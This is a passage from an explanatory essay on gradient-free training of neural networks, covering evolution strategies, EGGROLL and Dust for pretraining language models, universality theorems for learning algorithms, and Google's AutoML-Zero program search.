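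### Picking good copies or averaging bad ones

Dailey and colleagues also tested whether ES could use only its best copy. At each step they took the best of the 30 copies, shrank its change to the length of a normal ES update, and applied it to the parent. This improved the model, even when the full-size change had made the best copy worse than the parent, but normal ES improved it significantly more.

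The linear model from the start of this discussion predicts that keeping only the best of 30 random changes makes less progress than averaging all 30. The best change lies on average 2.04 standard deviations along the gradient. Shrunk to the length of an ES update, it moves the weights 2.04α/√30, or 0.37α, in that direction, while averaging all 30 moves them α.

The two explanations seem to apply to different stages of training. Gan and Isola measured the density of better copies around pretrained models, and Dailey and colleagues found plenty of them at the start of their runs. Once the model is on the ridge, a method that keeps its best copies with their random changes at full size finds few improvements, but ES can continue. Consistent with this, Gan and Isola found that RandOpt's gains levelled off with more guesses and larger models, and suggested that further progress might require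 moving farther from the pretrained weights.

A single round of averaging doesn't achieve much either. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of selected copies into one model, accuracy on Countdown rose from 66.6% to 68.4%. ES works by repeating a small, noisy improvement hundreds of times, and RandOpt gets most of its results by combining many answers. Neither relies on finding one outstanding mutant, which is how people usually picture evolution by selection.

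### Why so much noise is harmless

Both methods work only if the model can tolerate large random changes. The usual explanation is that the task has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that it constrains only a few combinations of weights and leaves the rest free. A search in a few random directions can then reach a solution, much as a random line through a room will almost always hit a wall if extended far enough. If the task required a precise value for each of a billion weights, the solution would be like a single point in the room, which a random line would almost never pass through.

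Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that common pretrained models have a very low intrinsic dimension. Fine-tuning them in a space with few dimensions worked as well as fine-tuning all the weights. Cendra and colleagues cite a more extreme result, in which a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K after training adjusted only 13 numbers.

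Their own method searches a random 64-dimensional slice of weight space, using a statistical model of earlier scores to choose each new guess. Its best single copy from 200 guesses matched or beat the best of RandOpt's 1,000 in most of their tests. On MATH-500, however, it raised scores on the problems used for selection but scored slightly below the original model on new ones.

Low dimension could also help explain why density grows with model size. Liang, Song and colleagues studied the curvature around language models in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), and *Neural Thickets* cites their finding that a few directions account for most of the improvement. Cognizant's summary of the work, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), adds that larger models effectively have fewer directions with significant curvature.

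Hoy and colleagues, who independently derived the split into signal and noise, found that the weights followed a random walk both as a whole and within the large weight matrices. The matrices would behave this way if the score did not depend on them. Only the small normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, clearly departed from a random walk.

### What pretraining supplies

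Gan and Isola tested whether RandOpt depends on pretraining. It scored close to zero on Countdown when it started from random weights, regardless of model size. It also failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, so the model has to be good enough as well as pretrained.

The effect also appeared in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. The network was pretrained on a mixture of straight lines, waves and other shapes, and 1,000 randomly changed copies of it were tested on a straight line. The copies continued the line in many different ways, and some fitted it well. Without pretraining, none of the copies fitted it well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, and the random changes did not improve it. Random changes helped only when the network had learned several kinds of curve and was not already predicting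 the right one.

Even in pretrained models, random search finds only some abilities. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tried it on 18 language models. They tested 300 randomly changed copies, kept the best 20 and checked those on new inputs. On GSM8K, the search found copies that were still better on the new inputs for 12 of the models. They then tried nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language, returning the last word of the input, or applying an arbitrary cipher.

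For each behaviour, they had already used gradient descent to train a fixed set of numbers that produces it when added to the activity inside the model. They stretched and rotated these additions to see how much error each behaviour tolerates. Random search found a better copy in 17% of the most tolerant quarter of cases and in none of the least tolerant quarter. For three of the nine behaviours, it found no better copy in any model. A larger search might find some, since 300 guesses is far fewer than RandOpt's 5,000.

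Gröger and colleagues also tested a 7B OLMo model at different points in its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, training a small addition of the same kind raised the model's accuracy at classifying texts from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until pretraining had reached about 105 billion tokens. The adaptation worked on each kind of task only after the model had learned enough in pretraining to support it.

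These results make fine-tuning much weaker evidence that evolution could produce general AI. Pretraining by gradient descent supplied most of the abilities and seems to have created the conditions in which crude search works. Gan and Isola suggest that this may help explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards sometimes improves a model. If most small changes help, an improvement is little evidence that the search method is good.

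Gan and Isola compare pretraining to biological evolution, which tends to produce animals that can adapt quickly during their lifetimes. The gradient descent used in pretraining then corresponds to evolution, and RandOpt and ES correspond to learning within a lifetime, although ES is itself an evolutionary method.

The ES paradox does not depend on pretraining, however. Dailey and colleagues reproduced it in an image network with 60,000 weights, trained from random weights on MNIST. Each training step used 16 copies, and for nearly all of training those copies were worse than the parent, which kept improving. By the same formula as before, the noise-to-signal ratio was only about 61, compared with 15,000 for the language model. Recognising digits is also far easier than learning a language.

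## Training language models from scratch without backpropagation

Pretraining is a better test of evolutionary search than fine-tuning because the weights start out random, but it is also a harder one. *Neural Thickets* found that random guesses around an untrained network were useless, and *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (2025) reports that the gradients of a model's layers during pretraining are spread over many directions. Fine-tuning seems to depend on only a few directions. A search that starts from random weights therefore probably needs far more than 30 candidates per step.

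Two recent methods make it practical to test that many candidates. EGGROLL, from November 2025, runs each candidate with little compute. Dust, from October 2026, tests thousands of variations in one pass through the network.

### Why many candidates waste a graphics processor

A graphics processor (GPU) multiplies numbers much faster than it fetches them from memory, so it runs efficiently only if it uses each fetched number many times. When 1,000 requests pass through the same layer of a language model together, the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it 1,000 times. In plain ES, each candidate has its own weights, so if each processes one token at a time, the GPU uses every fetched weight for only one multiplication and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

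A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights, so 1,000 candidates need almost 17 billion random numbers for that layer alone. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 candidates and gave each one hundreds of problems to answer. That keeps the GPU busy but leaves few candidates to compare.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces how many random numbers each perturbation needs. Its method, EGGROLL (Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning), builds each perturbation by multiplying two thin matrices. In the simplest case, called rank one, these are two lists of random numbers, a and b, with 4,096 entries each, so the layer needs 8,192 random numbers per candidate. The change to the weight in row i and column j is a_i × b_j, as in a multiplication table. A perturbation of rank r is the sum of r such tables,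 divided by √r to keep its size the same.

The program never has to write out the table. For an input x, the candidate's output is the normal output plus σ × (b·x) × a, where b·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a is (1, −2), b is (3, 0.5) and x is (2, 4). Then b·x is 8, and the correction is σ times (8, −16). The full table, with rows (3, 0.5) and (−6, −1), gives the same result. The normal output takes most of the computation, but all candidates share it, and each adds only its own small correction. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of just using the model, about a hundred times faster than plain ES with large populations.

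A rank-one table is severely restricted because every row is a multiple of the same list b. The update to the weights avoids this restriction because it adds up many tables, each with its own a and b and weighted by its candidate's score. Each table can add one independent direction, so 4,096 rank-one candidates are enough to make the update to this layer full-rank. The team's main experiments all used enough candidates for a full-rank update. In 16 reinforcement learning tasks that started from random weights, EGGROLL matched OpenAI's version of ES on seven, beat it on seven and lost on two.

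### How good the approximation is

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that as the number of weights, d, grows, the average ES update converges to the ordinary gradient if the size of the noise, σ, shrinks faster than 1/√d. A random perturbation has a length of about σ√d, so under this condition candidates get closer and closer to the current weights, where the score changes almost linearly. The score may have jumps elsewhere, but not near the current weights. When σ shrinks exactly as fast as 1/√d, some effects of curvature remain, and when it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit on some ordinary functions.

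With a further condition on how quickly the curvature changes, EGGROLL's update converges to the same gradient, even at rank one. This result holds in the limit, so it doesn't establish whether a particular σ is small enough for a particular model. It also concerns the average over infinitely many candidates.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) analyzes EGGROLL at a fixed rank and a fixed noise size. EGGROLL weights each perturbation as if it came from a normal distribution over all the weights, but its low-rank perturbations don't quite follow that distribution. As a result, the average update is the gradient of a smoothed objective with some components damped more than others, and this damped version need not be the gradient of any function. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function of four weights with a clear peak. Rank-one EGGROLL moves away from the peak in one direction, while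 rank-two EGGROLL moves toward it.

That example requires noise large enough to reach well beyond the peak. On quadratic functions, EGGROLL's average update is exactly right at every rank and noise size, so the problem arises only where a quadratic describes the score poorly over the range of the perturbations.

The cost in extra sampling noise is tiny. With N mirrored pairs of perturbations, and a score that changes in a straight line, the squared error of the estimate for a layer with m outputs and n inputs is

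(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r) / N

times the squared length of the gradient. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer at rank one, the last term adds 16,386 to 16,777,217, or 0.098%. But the 16,777,217 is still there, so EGGROLL makes candidates cheaper without reducing the number that an accurate estimate needs.

Kaya and Hashemi also proposed LOO-ROLL, which tests each perturbation once instead of as a mirrored pair and compares its score with the average of the others. LOO-ROLL was significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments with equal training time, and significantly worse in none. On GSM8K, the gain was 2.9 points for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 14.1 points for one with 8 billion. They did not test LOO-ROLL on pretraining.

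### A million candidates for an integer-only model

For their pretraining experiment, Sarkar and colleagues designed a network that backpropagation can't train directly. All its weights are 8-bit integers. It has no activation functions, so its only nonlinearity comes from clipping numbers too large for the format. The network is recurrent, with six layers of width 256, and it learned to predict text one character at a time. At each step the population shared 16 sequences of text, and the program updated the weights after every 100 tokens.

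The team varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 candidates, all on a single GPU. The largest population in OpenAI's 2017 experiments was 1,440. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones on the same data, which suggests that the one- or two-candidate methods some researchers use for fine-tuning would not work here.

The best score was 3.40 bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and blind guessing scores 8. A transformer with the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation, scored 3.58.

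This result doesn't show that evolution beats backpropagation, because the two networks have different designs. Without a gradient-trained recurrent network of similar size, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the design. The team also trained the transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent, although transformers learn much better with Adam or AdamW. Both methods used 16 sequences per step, but the largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. With backpropagation, that much computation could have trained a larger model or allowed many more passes over the text. Sarkar and colleagues present the result as a sign that extra computation can make up for limited data. Both scores are also poor, since gzip, an ordinary file compressor, needs about 3 bits per byte for English text.

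The experiment does show that scores alone can train a language model from random weights, in a number format that has no useful derivatives. Evolutionary methods are a natural fit for such networks, but even there gradients are hard to beat. Neurons in a spiking network, for example, either fire or don't, so they have no useful derivative. Researchers usually substitute the derivative of a smooth curve and use backpropagation. Patankar and Gowda (2026), in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, trained a small spiking network to recognise digits. Rank-one EGGROLL took 3.4 seconds per generation, compared with 13 for plain ES, and was similarly accurate. Their best EGGROLL setting reached 79.2% accuracy, while backpropagation with the substitute derivative reached 94.0%. They attributed the gap to being able to run only 100 generations.

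### Costs that grow with the square of the model

*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) explains that the number of perturbations this kind of pretraining needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of weights, as does the computation for testing each one. The computation per training step therefore grows with the square of the number of weights, so a model a thousand times larger would need a million times as much.

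Their remedy is to avoid training one large network. They sorted the training text into clusters and trained a separate small recurrent network on each one, so that random changes to one network add no noise to the scores of the others. They compared this with EGGROLL and with SPSA, an older zeroth-order method that is close to ES with mirrored pairs. All the models had about 8.4 million weights and used roughly 150 GPU-hours:

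| Method | Test loss, bits per byte | WikiText-103, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate networks | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| SPSA, 64 to 1,024 perturbations | 2.89–3.04 | 3.25–3.40 |
| EGGROLL | 3.19 | 3.59 |

EGGROLL came last in the tests by Chaubard and colleagues, although they were comparing it with their own rival method. The separate networks can't share what they learn, which is a disadvantage for language because grammar is the same whatever the subject. By the square law, training a single network of 8.4 billion weights for the same number of steps with the same accuracy would take about 150 million GPU-hours.

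### Dust

Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026) at Q Labs, a small research lab, tried to escape this law with *Dust*, which adds noise to a layer's outputs instead of its weights. They call it the first zeroth-order method that can compete with backpropagation at pretraining transformers.

The one-weight example that introduced gradient descent illustrates the idea. There, w is 3, the input is 2, the output is 6 and the right answer is 10. Raising the output to 6.1 gives a squared error of 15.21, and lowering it to 5.9 gives 16.81, so the error changes by −8 per unit of output. Since the output is 2w, the error changes by −8 × 2 = −16 per unit of weight, which matches the result from calculus. In the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the program only has to measure how the error responds to each of the 4,096 outputs. Multiplying each response by each of the 4,096 inputs, which are already known, gives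 an estimate for all 16.8 million weights.

Dust also gets many scores from each pass. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so every position has its own error. Dust gives each token its own random noise and scores each variation separately, so one pass through a few thousand tokens tests a few thousand variations. Dahal and colleagues call this a virtual population.

Adding a list *a* to a layer's output for an input *x* has the same effect, for that token, as changing the weights by the table *a* × *x*, divided by the squared length of *x*. Dust is therefore closely related to rank-one EGGROLL, but uses the token's own input *x* in place of the random list *b*. This helps explain Dust's advantage, because in thousands of dimensions a random *b* is almost perpendicular to *x*, so most of the change that EGGROLL tests has no effect on the token and only adds noise to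 the update.

The difficulty is that noise at one token can, through attention, change the predictions at later tokens, which have noise of their own. 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, describes how Dust deals with this. A token's reward is the improvement in its own prediction plus a share of the improvements at later tokens, with a setting that reduces the share for more distant ones. Dust perturbs different types of layer separately and stores the results of the unperturbed pass to avoid repeating work. Inside the attention layers, it rewards noise according to how the noise changes the layer's output, using its earlier estimate of the error there instead of the prediction error.

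### Results and costs of Dust

Dahal and colleagues trained transformers with 2 million to 243 million weights on up to 20 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. Even if the largest model was trained on all 20 million, it had less than one token for every ten weights. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is about twenty tokens per weight.

Dust's estimates aligned more closely with backpropagation's gradient as the number of noise samples grew. This held at every scale tested, up to a billion tokens, well beyond the longest training run with Dust.

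The 243M model reached a lower loss than one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, and gained more from additional samples. This conflicts with the usual expectation that a larger model needs more perturbations. The reason may be partly that the number of outputs in a square layer grows only with the square root of the number of weights. But larger models usually reach a lower loss with backpropagation too, so the result shows that the search still worked in a larger model, not that size made the gradient easier to estimate.

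Dust did much better than EGGROLL. According to 机器之心, EGGROLL with 16,384 candidates did worse than Dust with 64 noise samples. Those counts differ by a factor of 256, but they aren't directly comparable because each Dust sample yields a separate score for every token. By extrapolating their curves, Dahal and colleagues estimated that Dust's overall advantage was 1,000 to 10,000 times for training runs of a million tokens or more. They had adapted EGGROLL to transformers themselves.

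Dust still needs far more computation than backpropagation, and 机器之心 reports that this would have to fall by several orders of magnitude for Dust to be a candidate for replacing it. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) describes a contest that the lab launched afterwards, in which Dust took 1.76 hours to train a model with 37.7 million weights on 10 million tokens. Backpropagation would need about 2.3 × 10^15 operations for the same training, by the usual rough estimate of six operations per weight per token. A current data-centre GPU can do that many in well under a minute.

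The claim that Dust sometimes beats backpropagation is weaker than it sounds, partly because some of the wins come from curves fitted to the results and not from training runs. The comparison also depends on the optimiser, as it did for EGGROLL. With plain stochastic gradient descent, Dust matches backpropagation on the contest's task, but with AdamW it falls behind. Its loss was 4.167, compared with 3.769 for backpropagation with Adam. These losses are equivalent to picking at random from about 65 and 43 equally likely tokens, respectively.

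An outside group, SOTAAZ Lab, repeated the comparison. According to 机器之心, the lab largely reproduced the results for one pass through the data with plain gradient descent, but found only a small difference between the methods and no clear advantage for Dust. When the lab gave backpropagation a better optimiser, or let it go over the same data several times, backpropagation did clearly better and used much less compute.

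Supporters of forward-only training also point to its low memory use. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues object that comparisons with backpropagation usually leave out checkpointing, in which backpropagation stores only some of its intermediate results and recomputes the rest. In their tests, backpropagation with checkpointing was faster and more accurate than the forward-only methods.

### Whether this is still evolution

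ES lacks the separate families of a genetic algorithm, but each of its candidates is still a complete network scored on its overall behaviour. The same is true of EGGROLL but not of Dust, whose noise lasts for only one token, so there is never a mutant network that could be kept. Dust also needs access to the inputs and outputs of every layer, while ES can treat the network as a black box. Dust is a zeroth-order method, but it is evolution only in a loose sense. Dahal and colleagues mostly describe it as search, and trace the idea to node perturbation, a decades-old technique for training neural networks.

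The contest has since moved even further from evolution. Within ten days, participants cut the time needed to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds, partly by spreading the work over several GPUs. The largest speedup came from replacing random noise with a fixed set of plus and minus patterns, called a Hadamard cycle. For example, suppose raising two neurons together lowers the loss by 5, and raising the first while lowering the second lowers it by 1. If the effects simply add up, the first neuron accounts for 3 and the second for 2, so two tests give both effects exactly, without random sampling. Q Labs describes the new method as working "without a population". Another successful entry measures the error signal once at the top of the network and sends it to every block, which is close to what a backward pass does.

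These entries also reached a loss of 3.676, better than backpropagation with Adam, though backpropagation with the winning entry's optimiser still does better. Q Labs cautions that most of the records are tuned to this one task and that larger models will need more fundamental changes. Still, much of Dust's compute use seems to have come from its random sampling, the part that most resembles mutation, rather than from the lack of a backward pass.

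Q Labs argues for this research on the grounds that methods relying on brute computation tend to win in the end. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself and overtook a version that had started from human games. The lab suspects that backpropagation explores possible networks poorly, and that a search might find ones that generalise better from less data. But its main evidence that Dust works is that Dust's estimates approach backpropagation's gradient. The closer they get, the more nearly training follows the path backpropagation would have taken, and backpropagation needs much less computation to follow it. Sarkar and colleagues' theorem implies the same for EGGROLL when the noise is very small. Any advantage over backpropagation has to come from the remaining differences, or from networks that have no gradient to follow. Of the language models here, only EGGROLL's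 integer network had no gradient.

These runs started from scratch, so they avoid one objection to the fine-tuning results, that gradient descent had already trained the models. But people still chose the architectures and wrote the text, and the text supplies a right answer at every token. The feedback on an animal's genes is far less detailed, roughly the number of offspring the animal leaves after a lifetime of actions. EGGROLL could work with a single score like that, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dust comes closest to backpropagation at pretraining, but it would lose most of its advantage with a single score, because its virtual population depends on scoring each token separately.

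## Search spaces that contain every learning algorithm

EGGROLL and Dust search for a network's weights, while people decide how the network learns. Searching for a better learning algorithm, the second of Clune's pillars, requires a space that contains one. In theory, the space of a recurrent network's possible weights contains every learning algorithm, as do the space of starting weights for gradient descent and the set of all computer programs. These results depend on assumptions that matter in practice, and the proofs don't show how long a search would take.

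### A computer's memory in two numbers

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation a real computer can. It has a control unit with a limited number of states, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine. Each neuron in their networks computes a weighted sum of the others' previous activities, with fractions as weights, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

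The difficult part is representing the unlimited tape with a fixed number of neurons. Siegelmann and Sontag cut the tape at the machine's current position and treated each half as a stack, which gives access only to its top symbol. They stored each stack as a single number, a base-4 fraction in which the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1.

For example, a stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from the top down becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2 gives 1.4375, which clips to 1, the top symbol. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 gives 0.4375, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the remaining 0, 1. To add a symbol, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. Neurons can do all of this with weighted sums. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program it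 receives.

Clune applies this result to recurrent networks that learn through their activity alone. A learning algorithm is a computation that takes in examples and produces predictions, so some network of this kind can run it.

The proof requires unlimited precision. A number in the usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, and each symbol takes up two of them, so one neuron could hold only about 12 symbols. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that the proof also assumes unlimited computing time between inputs, whereas recurrent networks in practice do a fixed amount of work for each symbol. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can't check, for example, whether brackets match when they can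 be nested to any depth. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) extends the universality result to the transformer, but it also assumes arbitrary precision.

A laptop is also a finite automaton, since its memory is finite, yet it can run many useful learning algorithms, so finite precision doesn't make the idea worthless. But a real network has to spread its memory over many neurons, so the figure of 1,058 neurons doesn't indicate how large it would need to be. Even the idealised universal network needs a program as part of its input, and if nobody knows a program that learns well, someone still has to search for one.

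### What one gradient step can do

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) is the best-known example of the other version of Clune's second pillar, the search for good starting weights. In *Meta-Learning and Universality*, Finn and Levine (2017) proved that MAML can express as many learning algorithms as a recurrent network can if the network it trains is deep enough, even though its inner loop is always gradient descent.

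They treated a learning algorithm as a function that takes a training set and a new input and returns a prediction. They showed that for any continuous function of this kind, there are starting weights from which a single gradient step leads to a network that approximates the function as closely as desired.

The proof uses the gradient to carry information. Before the gradient step, the network predicts 0 for the training example. If the correct label is y, the derivative of the squared error is −2y, so a label of 3 gives −6 and a label of 5 gives −10. The step therefore stores a record of the example and its label in the weights. When the new input arrives, this record activates another part of the network, which computes the prediction the target algorithm would have made. The step doesn't need to reduce the error, and the construction works even when the gradient points in the wrong direction.

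The theorem does not hold for every measure of error. The absolute error has a derivative of −1 for both labels, so the network can't recover which label was correct. Squared error preserves the label, and so does cross-entropy, the usual measure for classification. With several training examples, the theorem covers only algorithms that ignore the order of the examples. It also assumes a very small step and inputs from a limited range.

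The proof can require an enormously deep network. A gradient step on one example changes each layer only by a rank-one matrix, like the perturbations in EGGROLL, so the proof chains many layers together. In the version that Finn and Levine call simple but inefficient, each layer handles one combination of training input and new input. If each input could take 100 values, the network would need 10,000 of these layers. For black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, it would need about 10^472. Finn and Levine thought a much more efficient proof was likely.

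*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) avoids this explosion. It proves that networks of manageable size, trained by stochastic gradient descent, can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, if they start from specially constructed weights. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) sketches how a network can emulate another algorithm this way. Some of the starting weights form a circuit that runs the algorithm, and others serve as its memory. To change some bits of memory, the network guesses the label at random and outputs the opposite. If the guess was right, the output is wrong, and backpropagation changes the chosen bits. Gradient descent only writes to memory here, and whoever builds the starting weights must already have the learning algorithm.

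### Darwin Complete environments

Clune modelled his term "Darwin Complete" on "Turing complete" and used it for encodings that can express any learning environment. A learner placed in one of these environments need not be universal itself. His example was the Generative Teaching Network (GTN), which generates training data for another network. A recurrent GTN would be Turing complete, so in theory it could generate anything from labelled pictures to a virtual world with sound and touch.

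*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) reports a much more modest experiment. A generator turns random numbers and a label, such as "7", into an image. A new network, the student, trains on these images for a few steps, and the program measures its error on real images. The program then backpropagates that error through the student's entire training to update the generator's weights, so the outer loop uses gradients instead of evolution. The team tried adding gradient estimates from evolution strategies because training was unstable, but it still broke down when the student took more steps. Rescaling the weights worked better.

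On handwritten digits, students learned more in 32 steps from generated images than from real ones. They also learned significantly better from the generator than from training images whose pixels were optimised directly. Direct optimisation can produce any set of images, while the generator can produce only some sets because it draws every image with the same weights. The generator is an indirect encoding of the training data, and the regularity it imposes seems to have made the search easier.

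Such and colleagues used GTNs to train other networks to recognise digits and small photographs, and to balance a pole on a cart. They suggested that, because GTNs can encode any environment, something like them may be necessary for truly open-ended algorithms. Clune warned that GTNs "may prove too expressive", which would make their search space intractable. He suggested confining the environments to a physics simulator based on the laws of our world. This would give up Darwin completeness, but the search space would be smaller and the skills learned would be more relevant to us. He did not have an answer for what score an open-ended environment generator should maximise.

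### AutoML-Zero

A general-purpose programming language can express any algorithm, given enough memory and time, so the set of all programs includes every learning algorithm. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) tested whether evolution could find learning algorithms by assembling programs from basic mathematical operations.

Each candidate has a small memory of single numbers, vectors and matrices, and three functions that use it. Setup initializes the memory, Predict makes a prediction from an example, and Learn receives the correct answer and adjusts the memory. To test a candidate, the system runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new examples. Each line of a function applies one of 65 operations to the memory, such as adding two vectors or taking a sine. The team chose operations that people typically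 learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives.

In the main experiments, the search began with empty programs. In each cycle, it picked ten programs at random, copied the best one, usually mutated the copy, and added it to the population. It also removed the oldest program, so even the best one survived only through its descendants. A mutation could insert or delete a line, replace a whole function with random lines, or change a detail, such as the address a line reads from. Populations on different processors regularly exchanged programs.

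The tasks were tiny, so one processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The system also reused the score of any program that behaved identically to an earlier one, and stopped testing weak programs early.

### How fast the number of programs grows

In one experiment, Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that appear in a small neural network trained by gradient descent, and fixed the length of Learn at nine lines. The memory had four addresses for single numbers, eight for vectors and two for matrices. A line that adds two vectors has two inputs and one output, each with eight possible addresses, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different lines. Counting the other seven operations in the same way gives 1,608 possible lines for Learn. Suppose that 1,000 processors each tested 10,000 programs a second:

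| Lines in Learn | Possible versions | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,608 | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 2.6 million | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 4.2 billion | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 8 days |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 34 years |
| 9 | 7.2 × 10^28 | 230 trillion years |

Predict had three lines with 896 possibilities each, which multiplies every figure by another 719 million. Together, the two functions have about 5 × 10^37 possible versions, not counting Setup.

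Many programs in the search space do the same thing. For example, renaming the memory addresses gives 10,080 equivalent versions of the program that evolution eventually found. If only those versions worked, random search would still need about 5 × 10^33 attempts on average to find one.

Real and colleagues used random search on simpler problems to measure how rare working programs are. One problem was linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of eight inputs and the program has to learn the weights. Even though the team again fixed the lengths of the functions and allowed only the necessary operations, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard hand-written learner. For another trivial task, the figure was as low as one in 10^12. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as working programs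 became rarer.

### What evolution found

When the data came from a small neural network instead of a linear formula, random search found no solution. Evolution did, but its solution depended on the number of tasks. With only one task, the evolved program contained the formula of the network that had produced the data, with that network's weights written into the code. When the team scored each program on many tasks, up to 100 at a time, no fixed weights could suit them all, and evolution produced a two-layer network together with the backpropagation code that trained it.

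This experiment used 1,000 processors, which could have tested at most about 4 × 10^12 programs in five days, the standard length of a run. That is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. But people had given the search exactly the right operations and the right number of lines.

The main experiment gave it less help. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, and Learn could have up to 45 lines. The tasks were to distinguish two kinds of object in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with each photograph reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. Each search ran on 10,000 processor cores, or about 1.2 million core-hours over five days. In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting algorithm beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The team then tested the best algorithm at full image size, and on pairs of classes from other collections. These are the percentages of correct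 answers:

| Images | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Evolved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

The two competing algorithms were simple, but the team made the comparison fairer by tuning them with as much computation as it had spent finding and tuning the evolved algorithm.

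The winning program added noise to its input, multiplied two noisy versions of the input together, and rescaled each gradient to the same length. It made its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all training steps. Summing the weights mattered most, and accuracy fell by 4.11 points without it. All of these steps resemble techniques researchers already knew.

Real and colleagues also started some searches from the working two-layer network and varied the conditions. Evolution added a useful kind of noise in 8 of 30 runs with only 80 training examples, but never with 800. When training had to be short, it added a learning rate that shrinks over time in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer. Both are standard responses to these conditions, so the search was adapting its algorithms to the task.

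People still did much of the work. They wrote the loop that alternates Predict and Learn, chose the tasks, and interpreted the evolved code, much of which did nothing. They also had to repair some programs before they worked on larger images. For example, one program used the length of a vector as its learning rate because that length happened to be a good value on the small tasks.

AutoML-Zero's space is not strictly universal either. Its functions can't contain loops, so evolution has to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The team acknowledged that the space could not represent convolution or batch normalisation, which needs many examples at once.

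### Finding what a space contains

A universality theorem shows that a search space contains a solution, but it doesn't limit how many candidates a program might have to test to find it. For example, knowing that the set of all text files contains the code of every future AI system doesn't bring us closer to building one.

The layout of the space strongly affects how well a search works. In a smooth encoding, small changes to a candidate usually cause small changes in its behaviour, so a search can use scores to choose a direction. Program code is rarely smooth, because one wrong memory address can ruin an algorithm. Neural network weights usually are smooth, which is why gradient descent and ES work on them, but the networks in universality proofs are exceptions. In Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, removing a symbol multiplies any error in the stored number by four. After ten removals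 in a row, an error of one millionth has grown to about 1, so a slightly altered network could run a completely different computation. The proof shows that such networks exist at isolated points, which a search guided by scores would have little chance of finding.

A search can be much shorter when partial solutions raise the score. Guessing all nine lines of the Learn function at once means choosing among 7.2 × 10^28 possibilities. If each correct line raised the score on its own, testing the lines one at a time would take at most 9 × 1,608 = 14,472 attempts. Real problems lie between these extremes. In AutoML-Zero, learning a linear model by gradient descent takes four lines, and any three of them don't learn without the fourth. Once evolution has found all four, it can build on them, and Real and colleagues credit such intermediate discoveries for evolution's advantage over random search.

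When a goal is distant, early progress towards it may not raise the score. Clune repeats an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to evolve intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. Every bacterium scores zero, so selection cannot favour any of them. A varied set of goals can help, because a solution to one problem may be a step towards another. Clune points to microwave ovens, which came from radar research and not from attempts to heat food faster. AutoML-Zero offers weak evidence that varied goals help. When the team searched only on photographs, 13% of runs beat a simple neural network on new photographs. When half of the processors searched on handwritten digits instead, 27% did. With only 30 runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

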